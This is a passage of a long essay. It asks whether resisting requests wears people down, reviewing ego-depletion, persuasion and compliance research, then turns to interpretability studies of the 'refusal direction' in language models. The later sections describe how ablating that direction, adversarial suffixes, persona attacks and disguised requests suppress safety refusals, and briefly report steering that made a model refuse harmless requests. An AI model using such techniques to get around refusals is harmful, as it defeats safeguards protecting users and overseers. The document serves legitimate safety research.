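Baumeister's group still defends ego depletion. In *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), they wrote that its replicability "has now been well established" and that methods have improved with longer and stronger first tasks. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the large preregistered tests, which found effects between 0.04 and 0.10. The second may be right, but if depletion takes an hour or more to set in, most of the experiments that made the theory famous were too short to have found it.

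The theory has also changed. Baumeister and Vohs (2016) suggested that the brain probably cuts back its use of energy well before supplies run out. People can still use what is left when the task matters enough or when they expect to recover soon. This explains how someone who is supposedly depleted can perform well for a reward. It also makes the theory much harder to refute, because a researcher who finds no decline can always suppose that the participants used their reserves.

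### Motivation, opportunity cost and belief

Before the large replications, most psychologists took the decline for granted and argued about its cause. Michael Inzlicht and Brandon Schmeichel proposed that exerting self-control changes what people want. After people do something because they have to, they become less willing to make further effort and more interested in enjoyable things, and their attention shifts accordingly. On this view, the radish eaters could have carried on with the puzzles but no longer wanted to.

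A preregistered study of 686 participants by Inzlicht and colleagues in 2020 gave this idea some support. The researchers fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence for each possible answer and responds once the evidence reaches a boundary. After a demanding task, people's boundaries were lower, so they settled for less evidence before answering, but their ability to inhibit a wrong response was unimpaired. They seem to have taken less care rather than lost the ability to control themselves.

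Other results are less favourable to the motivational account. In the 36-laboratory project, people who had done the demanding task reported being no less motivated for the next one. This evidence is not decisive, because performance declined little, so there was little for a loss of motivation to explain. Mlynski and colleagues tested the account more directly by offering some participants an incentive. If that account were right, the incentive would have affected effort differently depending on whether people were depleted. Instead, only the incentive predicted effort, and depletion made no difference.

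In 2013, Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed an explanation based on opportunity cost. A person can use certain mental abilities, such as working memory, for only a few things at once, so using them for one task means giving up something else. Kurzban's group argued that the feeling of effort is the mind's estimate of what the person is giving up. Marking essays feels harder with a phone on the desk than in an empty room, because the person could be doing something more rewarding on the phone. As the essays get duller, the person switches to the phone, but they haven't run out of mental fuel and would happily concentrate on an interesting game.

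This theory easily explains the effects of boredom and rewards. But nobody can directly observe how much a participant values the alternatives, so the theory can explain almost any decline after the fact. It makes a testable prediction only if researchers vary the alternatives themselves, for example by leaving a phone on the desk for some participants and not for others.

The most popular rival explanation is that willpower is limited only for people who believe it is. Veronika Job, Carol Dweck and Gregory Walton reported this in 2010, in a study of 60 people. Participants answered questions about whether mental effort leaves a person drained, then did the easy or hard version of the letter task, followed by the Stroop task. Only those who thought of willpower as limited made more errors after the hard version. Journalists and some psychologists took this as strong evidence against the strength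 model, since a belief should not be able to restore a resource that has run out.

Carruth, Ramos and Miyake (2023), in *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?*, noticed that the original analysis seemed to treat about 1,440 Stroop trials as if each came from a different person. A mistake like this makes chance differences look far more convincing than they are, because 24 answers from one participant provide much less evidence than one answer from each of 24 participants.

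Carruth and colleagues repeated the study with 187 people and a preregistered plan. They found no depletion overall, and no sign that it affected believers in limited willpower more. One analysis found a significant effect of belief in the opposite direction, but it disappeared when they removed one participant who had got 61.5% of the difficult trials wrong.

The original study used blurred text in the hard version of the letter task. In their replication, Carruth and colleagues used clear text instead so that the two groups would differ only in the rule. Job suggested to them that the blurring might matter, because a sloppy-looking page could make participants feel it was fine to slack off afterwards. That is possible, but the 2010 paper did not mention it, and if the effect depends on a badly printed page, we can learn little from it about willpower in general. The replication was also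 too small to detect a weak effect reliably.

The wider evidence that beliefs about willpower affect depletion is also weak. Carruth and colleagues counted 13 studies, including their own. Five found some evidence that beliefs matter, though in two of those the effect was the opposite of what was predicted. Seven of the eight that found no evidence were preregistered with public data, compared with only one of the five. Vohs and colleagues also measured these beliefs in more than 2,400 people and found they made no significant difference to depletion.

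### What a decline in performance can show

A short-term effect could still exist, but for the usual laboratory tasks it would have to be very small, with a d of perhaps 0.1 or less. People do feel more tired after demanding tasks. In the 36-laboratory project, the effect on reported fatigue was about 0.25, and depletion was stronger among those who felt more fatigued. This last finding came from an exploratory analysis and has the same weakness as Dang's, because fatigue was not randomly assigned.

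The evidence for fatigue after long periods of work is better. Radel and colleagues note that studies of continuous work on inhibition tasks have rarely found a decline within the first 40 minutes. In 2022, Antonius Wiehler and colleagues reported a possible physical basis for longer-term fatigue. People who spent over six hours on hard mental tasks had more glutamate, a signalling chemical, in part of the prefrontal cortex than people who did easy versions. They also became more inclined to choose quick or effortless rewards. If this finding holds up, the brain changes measurably over a long day of mental work. But the change is a substance building up rather than a fuel running out, and a working day is much longer than a few minutes of crossing out letters. Hagger and Chatzisarantis still believe that ego depletion is real and resembles mental fatigue, but they consider the short two-task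 experiment a problematic way to study it.

In Many Labs 3, people gave up on the anagrams about two thirds of a second sooner for each slot later in the session that they reached them. Having done the Stroop task made no difference to this decline. Something about the half-hour session made people less persistent, perhaps boredom or wanting to leave, but it had no detectable connection with how much self-control they had used. Even a large and reliable decline is therefore not enough by itself to show that people have run out of self-control.

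Rewards alone also don't settle whether self-control runs down with use. If a tired participant recovers as soon as someone offers money, their self-control cannot have run out completely. But that result still fits the revised strength model, in which people hold back part of a reserve. If the participant does not recover, the reserve may be gone, or the reward may have been too small.

The strength model needs a way to measure the resource separately from the behaviour it is meant to explain. The main candidate for the resource has been glucose, the sugar that fuels the brain. Early studies reported that self-control lowered glucose levels and that sugary drinks restored performance. Later experiments found that performance also recovered when people tasted something sweet without swallowing it. The taste cannot have refuelled the brain, so it more likely acted as a signal of reward. However,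 the glucose experiments come from the same literature as the original depletion effect, and their findings about reversing depletion are only as reliable as the evidence that depletion occurs.

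## Do people tire of saying no?

The big replications tested self-control in general, mostly with letters, puzzles and colour names, so they don't rule out the narrower claim that resisting other people wears us down. Turning someone down is awkward and arguing back takes thought, so both might be more tiring than a typical laboratory task such as crossing out letters. Resisting other people is also the closest human parallel to a model refusing a user who keeps pressing it.

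### Resisting an argument

Wheeler, Briñol and Hermann (2007), in *Resistance to persuasion as self-regulation*, proposed that people resist a persuasive message by thinking up objections, and that this takes self-control. Some of their participants first did an unrelated task that demanded self-control. Everyone then read a message in favour of something they opposed. Those who had done the first task thought of fewer objections and resisted the message less, especially when its arguments were weak.

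In the first of four studies by Edward Burkley (2008), people who had resisted a persuasive message did worse on a later self-control task, according to the abstract quoted in Bakadesuyo's blog post *Is offering candy to dieters a great way to sell them* (2011). The next two studies found that people whose self-control was already depleted were easier to persuade. The fourth found this particularly with strong arguments, which Burkley thought took more effort to resist.

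Wheeler's group found the larger effect with weak arguments, while Burkley found it with strong ones. Tired people may fail to notice that an argument is bad, or they may lack the energy to fight a good one. Both explanations are sensible, but a theory that can explain both results afterwards did not predict either of them.

Even if these findings are right, a reader who thinks of fewer objections ends up with a better opinion of the proposal, which is not quite the same as giving in while still disagreeing. In the rule h × R > θ, tiredness would lower h, the person's estimate of what is wrong with the request, as well as or instead of R.

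The later paper *When attitudes and habits don't correspond* (Itzchakov, Uziel and Wood, 2018) reports three studies with 98, 104 and 137 people. Depleted participants agreed more with a persuasive message, as in the earlier work, but were no more likely to change their behaviour. This gives the persuasion effect some support from a different research team. However, nobody seems to have repeated the original studies on a scale close to that of the 36-laboratory project, and most of them created depletion with the kind of short task that had almost no effect in that project. Burkley's first study is the exception, because resisting persuasion was itself supposed to cause the depletion.

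### Resisting a request

Fennis, Janssen and Vohs (2009), in *Acts of Benevolence*, applied the theory to requests for help, building on two experiments in *The path of least resistance* (Janssen, Fennis and colleagues, 2008). They noticed that many sales and fundraising techniques make people deal with several requests before the one that matters. They argued that responding to the early requests uses up self-control, so people fall back on simple rules, such as returning favours or helping people they like.

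In the first experiment by Fennis and colleagues, half of the 39 students answered 20 questions about their eating habits. The researchers then asked all the students to keep a food diary for two weeks, and 74% of those who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 40% of the others. The first group also came up with fewer arguments against their own position on tuition fees (3.1 versus 4.2), which the researchers used as a measure of depletion. In another experiment, 37 students answered either difficult or easy questions about tax. Those given the difficult questions were slower on the Stroop task and volunteered for an average of 2.3 future studies, compared with 0.95 for the others.

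These results are about people who said yes. Nobody in either experiment had to refuse a request before the target request, so the results don't show whether refusing is tiring, and at most suggest that dealing with questions is tiring.

The fourth experiment created depletion separately, by having some of the 108 students cross out letters under a complicated rule. The experimenter then did half the students a favour by excusing them from a boring maths test. Finally, a message on a computer asked how much time they would volunteer as research assistants. Students who had received the favour offered 96 minutes on average if they were depleted and 42 if they were not. Without the favour, both groups offered about 43 minutes.

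Even on the researchers' own figures, then, depletion mattered only when the situation contained a reason to agree. Under the simple resource account, a tired person should find it harder to refuse any request, including one with no favour attached. Janssen and Fennis later reported four experiments, in *Mindless resistance to persuasion* (2017), in which cues such as a disclaimer on an advertisement strengthened resistance in people with low self-control. If these results hold, running low on self-control makes people follow whatever cue is in front of them, including cues to refuse.

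The fifth experiment found a similar pattern with a compliment in place of the favour. After a compliment, 88.5% of depleted students agreed to take part in future studies, against 65.4% of rested students. Without one, the figures were 70.8% and 87.5%. Much of the pattern therefore comes from rested students being less willing to help after a compliment, which the theory gives no reason to expect.

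Another reason to be wary of these results is the size of the effect. In a follow-up with 46 people, those who had answered eight questions about their health worked on an unsolvable puzzle for 62 seconds, while those who had given directions worked on it for 142 seconds. This effect (d = 1.18), from a chat of two and a half minutes, is about twenty times the overall effect in the 36-laboratory project that Vohs later led.

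The p-values also look suspicious. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least this strong if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call anything under 0.05 significant. In four of the five experiments that measured compliance, the main test gave a value between 0.02 and 0.05. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would land in that range only about 12% of the time. We would expect this pattern if less successful analyses or experiments had gone unreported, although you can always find something odd in a set of numbers after seeing them.

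Some experiments were less successful. Ekker ran three studies of the same idea for a student thesis at the University of Twente, where Fennis and Janssen had worked, and reported that the results did not straightforwardly support it. Another thesis there, *The key behind sequential request techniques, priming or depletion*, found the opposite of depletion after a first request, and suggested that the request had prepared people for the next one. Neither student projects nor experiments with 37 or 39 participants are strong evidence.

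### Interrogation and parole

In 2012, the psychologist Deborah Davis and the law professor Richard Leo applied the theory to police interrogation. They argued that suspects need self-control to keep denying a crime. Suspects have to manage their fear, follow the interrogator's arguments, and weigh years in prison against the chance to end the interview now. Davis and Leo proposed that stress, lack of sleep and hunger wear down this self-control until some innocent people confess.

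Many known false confessions followed long interrogations. Leo and Steven Drizin earlier collected 125 proven cases, and the interrogations averaged 16.3 hours in those where they knew the length. Most police interviews end within an hour or two. But this sample contains only people who confessed, so we can't use it to estimate how many innocent suspects held out for 16 hours. A longer interrogation also gives the police more time to bluff about the evidence or hint at leniency.

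Experiments support part of the argument. In 2016, Steven Frenda and colleagues falsely accused 88 students of pressing a forbidden computer key. Half of those who had stayed awake all night signed a confession when first asked, compared with 18% of those who had slept. So exhaustion probably makes people give in more easily. But these students were exhausted from lack of sleep and had not yet refused anything. Davis and Leo could be right about tired suspects even if refusing doesn't tire people.

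Interrogators also change what a confession seems to mean. They may suggest that the offence was understandable, or that admitting it is the sensible way out. Melissa Russano and colleagues tested this in 2005 by questioning students about cheating on a task. When the interviewer played down how serious the cheating was, confessions rose from 46% to 81% among guilty students and from 6% to 18% among innocent ones. This happened without hours of questioning to wear the students down first. Real interrogations usually combine wearing down with reframing, so it is very hard to say which produced a given confession.

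The other famous example is a 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso, which covered 1,112 rulings by eight judges. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. Many people have cited this as proof that making decisions uses up mental energy.

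Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of the cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer tended to come last before a break, and they won parole about 15% of the time, against 35% for those with one. Danziger's group answered that the pattern remained after they took legal representation into account. In 2016, Andreas Glöckner pointed out that favourable rulings took longer, about 7.4 minutes against 5.2 for rejections, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will tend to finish the session with rejections. His simulations showed that this could produce a good part of the drop even if judges didn't tire.

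Even if the judges were tired, the study is odd evidence that people tire of saying no, because the judges refused more often as the session went on. Keeping a prisoner in jail was the easy, safe choice, so the most natural reading is that tired people go with the default. That could mean more refusals or fewer, depending on the setting.

### A small yes before a large one

In some well-known sales techniques, the seller gets a response to one request before making another. Psychologists have mostly attributed the success of these techniques to how people see themselves or the person asking, rather than to fatigue.

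In the foot-in-the-door technique, someone makes a small request that almost everyone will accept, then a larger one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser (1966) telephoned housewives and asked them to let a team of men into their homes to list their household products. About 22% of the women who had received no earlier request agreed. The figure was 53% among women who had answered a few questions about soap a few days earlier, and 33% among those who had only promised to answer them.

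Fennis and colleagues point to that last comparison as a sign that the effort of answering was what mattered. But doing something is also better evidence of what kind of person you are than promising to do it. Freedman and Fraser suspected that the women had come to see themselves as people who help with such things.

Their second experiment fits the fatigue explanation much less well. They asked homeowners to put up a large, ugly road-safety billboard in the front yard, and fewer than 17% agreed when this was the first request. Of those who had agreed two weeks earlier to display a small road-safety sign, 76% said yes. Even signing a petition about keeping California beautiful raised the figure to about 47%. A different person made each request, and any fatigue from the first would have worn off in the two weeks between them.

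Other experiments give the self-image explanation mixed support. Miron Zuckerman and colleagues (1979) asked people for a 25-minute interview. Of those with no earlier request, 45% agreed, compared with 64% of those who had first done an unpaid five-minute interview and 33% of those who had been paid for the short interview. This fits the self-image explanation if the paid group thought they had helped for the money. But Donald Gorassini and James Olson (1995) found that the people who came to see themselves as more helpful were not the ones who agreed to the larger request. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* (2022) notes that studies have not consistently replicated the effect of a small first act on later ones.

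Perhaps people want to behave consistently. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1995) measured how much people valued consistency, and only those with high scores became more likely to agree after a small request. Whatever the exact mechanism, the effect depends on how the person interprets having agreed earlier.

### A large no before a small yes

The door-in-the-face technique bears most closely on whether refusing is tiring, because it starts with a refusal. Someone makes a request so large that almost everyone turns it down, then asks for something smaller. In *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues (1975) asked university students to spend two hours a week for two years as counsellors to young offenders. When the students said no, the experimenter asked whether they would take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Half of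 them agreed, compared with 16.7% of students who were asked only about the zoo trip.

That result alone fits two explanations equally well. Refusing the large request may have drained the students, leaving them less able to refuse again. Or they may have seen the smaller request as a concession and felt they should concede something in return. Fennis and colleagues suggested the fatigue explanation in 2009 but did not test it. They thought refusing a moderate request would be more tiring than refusing an absurd one, because that refusal is harder to justify.

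Cialdini and colleagues had already run controls that separate the two. The table shows the percentage of people who agreed to the zoo trip in their three experiments and in a 2021 replication in Cologne.

| What came before the zoo request | 1975, first | 1975, second | 1975, third | Cologne, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.3 | 37.9 |
| Large request, same person asking | 50.0 | 55.5 | 54.1 | 51.3 |
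| Large request, someone else asking | | 10.5 | | |
| Both requests described, choice of either | 25.0 | | | |
| Another small request, same person asking | | | 33.3 | 29.6 |

The best evidence is the row in which someone else made the second request. These students had refused the same first request, so they should have been just as tired, but only two of the 19 agreed to go to the zoo. That makes sense if the technique relies on a concession, since a stranger making a small request hasn't conceded anything. The groups were tiny, but later meta-analyses also found that the technique stops working when the person asking changes.

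Making one moderate request before another didn't help either. Judging by how often people agreed to such requests, most of this group would have refused the first one. If refusing a moderate request is especially tiring, as Fennis and colleagues supposed, the group should have been more likely to agree to the zoo trip, but it wasn't in 1975 or in 2021.

The replication, *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (Genschow, Westfal and colleagues, 2021), was much larger than the original. SPSP's *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time?* reports that the team approached 410 people. The figures in the table come from passages of the paper that readers quoted on the annotation site Hypothesis (2021). The team excluded anyone who accepted the two-year commitment, which should, if anything, have made the effect look smaller, because those people would probably have agreed to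 the zoo trip too. But the replication did not include the condition in which a different person made the second request, so the most useful evidence against fatigue still comes mainly from the older work.

Door-in-the-face is also a weaker technique than the first experiment suggests. Meta-analyses put the average correlation between using it and getting agreement at about 0.1. If half of people agree overall, that means about 55% agree when it is used and 45% when it isn't. The gap in Cologne was similar, at 13 points, but the gap in the original experiment was 33. Thomas Feeley and colleagues (2012) found that the technique reliably increased how many people agreed to a request, but not how many carried it out.

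The concession explanation also has problems. People usually return favours even after a long time, but the door-in-the-face effect disappears quickly. In a 1975 experiment by Arnie Cann and colleagues, nearly 90% of people agreed to hand out road-safety leaflets immediately after refusing a bigger request, but only 50% did so a week or more later, compared with 62% of those who had heard no bigger request. Larger concessions also don't seem to work better than small ones. Daniel O'Keefe and Marianne Figge argued in 1997 that the real cause is guilt about the first refusal, which fades with time. Fatigue would fade too, so the effect of the delay doesn't distinguish guilt from fatigue. But people who feel guilty about refusing to help a good cause should still feel guilty when a different person asks them to help the same cause, so guilt doesn't easily explain the two students out of 19.

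Some experiments found that refusing makes people more likely to refuse again. In *To comply or not comply*, Snyder and Cunningham (1975) asked 32 people to answer a 50-question telephone survey, long enough that they would refuse. A different organisation then asked them to answer 30 questions, and they were less willing than people who had received no earlier call. Marlone Henderson found something similar, according to UT Austin's *Popular Door-in-the-Face Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013). When people who tend to think about themselves in abstract terms turn down an extreme request, they may conclude that they are not generous and refuse later requests too.

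The effect can also reverse when the request is wrong in itself. Magdalena Paska (2002) asked drivers in a supermarket car park to sign a petition to abolish parking spaces for disabled people, and 37.5% signed. Paska first asked another group of drivers to help collect signatures for the petition. They all refused, and only 12.5% then signed it. If saying no had worn them down, a larger share should have signed. A likelier explanation is that the first request made them think about what they were being asked to support.

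## What the refusal direction measures

Psychologists never found a reliable way to measure the resource that supposedly runs low in tired people. A language model with public weights is easier to study because researchers can record its hidden states and change them while it runs. Most research on refusal inside models builds on a method from 2024.

### Finding the direction and testing it

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 chat models, all long since superseded. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded its hidden states at the tokens the chat software adds to mark the end of the user's message. By that point the model has processed the whole request but has not begun its reply.

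At each layer and position, they averaged the hidden states for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

μ = (1/n) Σ x, over the n harmful requests

ν = (1/m) Σ x, over the m harmless requests

r = μ − ν

Here x is the hidden state for one request. Any two requests differ in topic, length and wording, but most of those differences cancel out in the averages. What remains in r is mostly what the harmful requests share and the harmless ones lack. Dividing r by its length gives the refusal direction, r̂ = r / ‖r‖, which has length 1. The projection of a hidden state onto it is

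p = r̂ · x

which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, the harmful average was (5, 4) and the harmless average was (2, 0). Then r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average has a projection of 6.2 and the harmless average has a projection of 1.2. A new request with the hidden state (4, 2) has a projection of 4.0, which is slightly closer to the harmful average's 6.2 than to the harmless average's 1.2.

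A difference between averages is only a correlation. To find out whether the direction affects refusal, Arditi and colleagues removed it from every hidden state while the model ran:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

In the example, (4, 2) becomes (1.6, −1.2), whose projection onto r̂ is zero. The component at right angles to r̂ stays the same. If the model then stops refusing, it needed that direction to refuse. They also ran the opposite test, adding r to the hidden states at one layer to see whether the model would refuse harmless requests.

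The subtraction gives a different candidate direction for every combination of layer and position. Arditi and colleagues chose the one that changed refusal most effectively on 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless requests with little effect on the models' other behavior, then tested it on new requests. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction made them refuse far fewer and often give unsafe answers, but barely changed their scores on most tests of general ability. When the direction was added, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list yoga's health benefits on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

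The single direction did not account for every refusal, even in these models. In another test, Llama-2 70B complied with 62.9% of harmful requests once the direction was removed, but with only 4.4% when it also had its default system prompt. The system prompt evidently caused refusals in some other way.

Arditi and colleagues also examined a jailbreak that adds a meaningless string to the end of a request. In the one small model they tested, the string lowered the projection to about the level of a harmless request, while random strings of the same length left it high. The parts of the model that contributed most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the string. This shift resembles dilution, but the amount of added text can't have caused it, because the random strings were just as long.

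They acknowledged that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Their method cannot separate these possibilities, because the models refused almost all the harmful requests and almost none of the harmless ones. The two groups therefore differed in both harmfulness and refusal, and r contains both differences.

### One direction or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions in another way. They started from a random direction and adjusted it until removing it stopped refusals and adding it caused them, with as little effect as possible on ordinary replies. In every model they tested, they found whole cones of such directions. A cone here is the set of mixtures

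r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

where the b's are basic directions at right angles to one another. The cones had up to five dimensions, though in the smaller models many of the mixtures in the larger cones worked poorly.

Directions at right angles can still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two such directions, the other often became weaker in later layers, because each layer computes its output from the whole hidden state. So they looked for directions that stayed just as strong when they removed the others, and found several. In one small model, removing four of these together stopped more refusals than removing the original direction did.

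A search for any direction that stops refusals could find ones the model never normally uses. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that text added to a request could weaken one of the new directions, and that this text got past refusal 36% of the time. But they optimised every direction towards the same example replies, so the directions may be less distinct than they look.

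*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, unanswerable questions and tasks the model can't do. The cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of the 11 had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced.

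Removing the safety direction had a less uniform effect than adding it. Removal nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests it should decline for other reasons, such as missing information. Adding a direction can therefore force a refusal even when the model wouldn't normally use that direction for the request, so removal better shows which directions the model relies on.

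The newest work also separates safety refusals from other refusals. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one direction is enough to suppress refusals that come from safety training but has little effect on refusals in general. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), adding a direction specific to missing knowledge made the model more likely to explain its refusal as a lack of knowledge, while adding a safety-specific direction made it more likely to cite safety. A single safety direction is therefore a reasonable first measure for harmful requests. It could still mislead if a model changes its reason for refusing partway through a conversation, since the projection would fall while the model kept refusing.

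### Separating harmfulness from refusal

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues collected harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, along with the usual refused harmful and accepted harmless requests. None of the requests used a jailbreak. They then compared hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. They had noticed that models refused much less without those closing tokens, which suggested that refusal might form there.

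At the end of the request, the hidden states grouped by harmfulness, so harmful requests that the model accepted were close to harmful ones it refused. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model accepted or refused, so accepted harmful requests were close to accepted harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues calculated the harmfulness direction from the hidden states at the end of the request, using the same subtraction of averages. In Llama 2, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only around 0.1.

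Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the two directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, it normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the model now took the request to be harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". For a harmful request, reversing the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

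Adding the refusal direction also changed "Certainly" to "No" for harmful requests, even though "No" there is an answer and not a refusal. When a reader raised a similar point on the forum LessWrong, where the team had presented the work, Zhao and colleagues replied that the name "refusal direction" is mainly a functional description, and that the direction may simply make the model produce words that mean refusal. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the harmfulness direction than about the refusal direction. A high refusal projection may show little more than that the model is about to start its reply with a word like "Sorry".

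Models can recognise harm without refusing. Zhao and colleagues found that further training to accept harmful requests barely changed the harmfulness signal. Llorente-Saguer (*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, 2026) could read harmful intent from the hidden states of 12 small models, including some with only pretraining and others whose refusal direction had been removed. A similar gap between recognition and refusal exists for unanswerable questions. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) found that at least 96% of the safety-refusal direction lay outside a ten-dimensional space that captured whether a question was unanswerable.

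Researchers may be able to read a signal that the model doesn't act on, as the earlier study of four models with different bases for refusal showed. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varied more between categories of risk than the refusal direction did. An average harmfulness direction could therefore miss some kinds of harm, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model no longer recognises them.

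### Models that reason before they reply

All this assumes that the model decides whether to refuse at the end of the prompt. But a reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, which becomes part of the context for its answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) had four models write five chains of thought for each of 1,946 requests, then five answers from each chain. Answers to the same request often varied between refusal and compliance, but answers from the same chain varied much less.

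For closer study, Yamaguchi and colleagues selected requests where the outcome depended heavily on the chain of thought. In a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the first sentence could determine the outcome, and two openings with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about its safety policies, moved towards its decision more gradually. Removing a refusal direction made all four models comply more often, though the effect was less reliable than in older chat models. It also often lowered the four models' scores on reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

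*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) measured how hidden states and written reasoning each affect refusal in one model of the same type, using 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. When the researchers shifted the hidden states away from refusal, the model complied with 39% of the requests if it kept its original reasoning, 70% if it had no reasoning, and 94% if it could write new reasoning. When they stopped the intervention but kept the new reasoning, the model still complied with 48%. Text can evidently preserve part of an intervention's effect after the intervention ends. A model's earlier replies in a conversation might do the same, but this experiment did not test that.

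Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, argue that much of the apparent deliberation comes too late to affect whether the model refuses. They trained a simple classifier on the hidden state at the first reasoning token. It scored 0.84 to 0.95 at predicting whether the model would ultimately refuse, where chance is 0.5. After about the first 20% of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. Switching reasoning on or off left the usual outcome the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the set of requests.

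These results conflict less than they seem to. Many requests are clear enough for a model to settle on complying or refusing almost at once, and Yamaguchi and colleagues limited their sentence-by-sentence analysis to requests where it hadn't. Both teams also found that the opening of the reasoning often determines whether the model refuses. But Ri's figures come from single requests to fairly small models, so they don't rule out a larger effect of reasoning in long conversations. Grok's multi-turn failure rate, for example, dropped sharply when Cisco's testers switched reasoning on.

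The refusal signal is also harder to read in reasoning models. *First Token Matters* (2026) looked at how models score words as they start to reason. Deep layers lowered the scores of words like "Sorry" and raised the scores of words like "Okay", even when the model went on to refuse. A low score for refusal words at that point therefore shows only that the model is about to start reasoning.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found a later drop in refusal. They trained a classifier to estimate from a hidden state how likely the model was to refuse, and applied it throughout the model's reasoning. In poorly defended models, the estimate stayed high until the last few tokens before the answer, then fell sharply. The team traced the fall to a small number of attention heads, the separate computations that run in parallel at each attention layer. Disabling about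 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%.

Yin and colleagues describe the high stretch as an intention to refuse. But they trained the classifier on harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, so it could have been detecting harm instead. If so, the drop at the end could be a loss of the harm signal rather than a failure to act on it.

### Reading the two signals together

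If researchers measure the harmfulness and refusal projections for the same request before and after some change to the context, there are four possible results:

| | Harmfulness stays high | Harmfulness falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal stays high** | The model recognises the harm and is set to refuse | The model no longer reads the request as harmful but is still set to refuse |
| **Refusal falls** | Something between recognition and refusal has failed | The model has reinterpreted the request |

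A fall in the refusal projection can't by itself distinguish the resource account from the reinterpretation account. Suppose the projection tracks the product h × R in the simple rule h × R > θ. If earlier refusals have halved the stock R, the product is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the stock is full but the conversation has halved the estimated harm h, the product is 0.45 × 1 = 0.45. The projection and the model's behaviour are the same in both cases, so only a separate measurement of h could distinguish them.

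Single-prompt jailbreaks can lower refusal alone or lower both refusal and harmfulness. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both projections in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B for three types of successful attack. Attacks that gave the model a different persona lowered refusal but left harmfulness high. Attacks that disguised the request as a programming task lowered both to about the level of harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues also found jailbreaks that lowered refusal while harmfulness stayed high. In their Qwen2 tests, a detector based on the model's harmfulness signal recognised 75% of the persuasive prompts that the model had not refused.

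Older evidence that jailbreaks lower both the harmfulness and refusal signals is now less clear. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) found that effective jailbreaks reduced perceived harmfulness in most of the four models they tested, though a larger reduction did not clearly mean a more successful attack. They measured mainly at the token that marks the end of the request, where Arditi and colleagues had found the refusal signal, so they may have partly measured refusal instead of harmfulness. They recognized this problem and repeated the analysis with an average over the whole request, but an average that includes the closing tokens may not fully separate the two signals.

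Chua and colleagues also found that attacks that rewrote the request in different terms don't fit the table neatly. These attacks lowered the harmfulness signal while the refusal projection stayed active, yet the model complied. So the refusal projection at the end of the prompt does not always predict what a model does. In both these attacks and the persona attacks, the harmfulness and refusal signals were strong again while the model was writing its harmful reply, apparently too late to stop it. A researcher could therefore conclude that the model had reinterpreted the request or that it had recognised the harm, depending on whether they measured the signals in the prompt or in the reply.

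The result also depends on which layer is measured. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions largely overlapped around layer 12 but were nearly at right angles by layer 27. Readings from the middle of that model would tend to show both signals falling together even if only one had changed.

If harmfulness falls at the end of the prompt and the model complies, that counts against the simple resource account, which holds that the model still recognises the harm when it complies. The account predicts the opposite pattern, in which refusal falls and harmfulness stays steady. But that pattern does not show that the model has used anything up, because the persona attacks produced it in a single prompt, before the model had refused anything. A persona may change what the model treats as its job without changing how harmful it judges the request to be. Dilution of the system prompt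 could also weaken the rule against helping without making the harm harder to recognise.

The refusal signal would be evidence that refusing uses up a resource only if it also fell after each refusal and recovered with rest, while the harmfulness signal stayed high.

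## How the refusal signal changes from turn to turn

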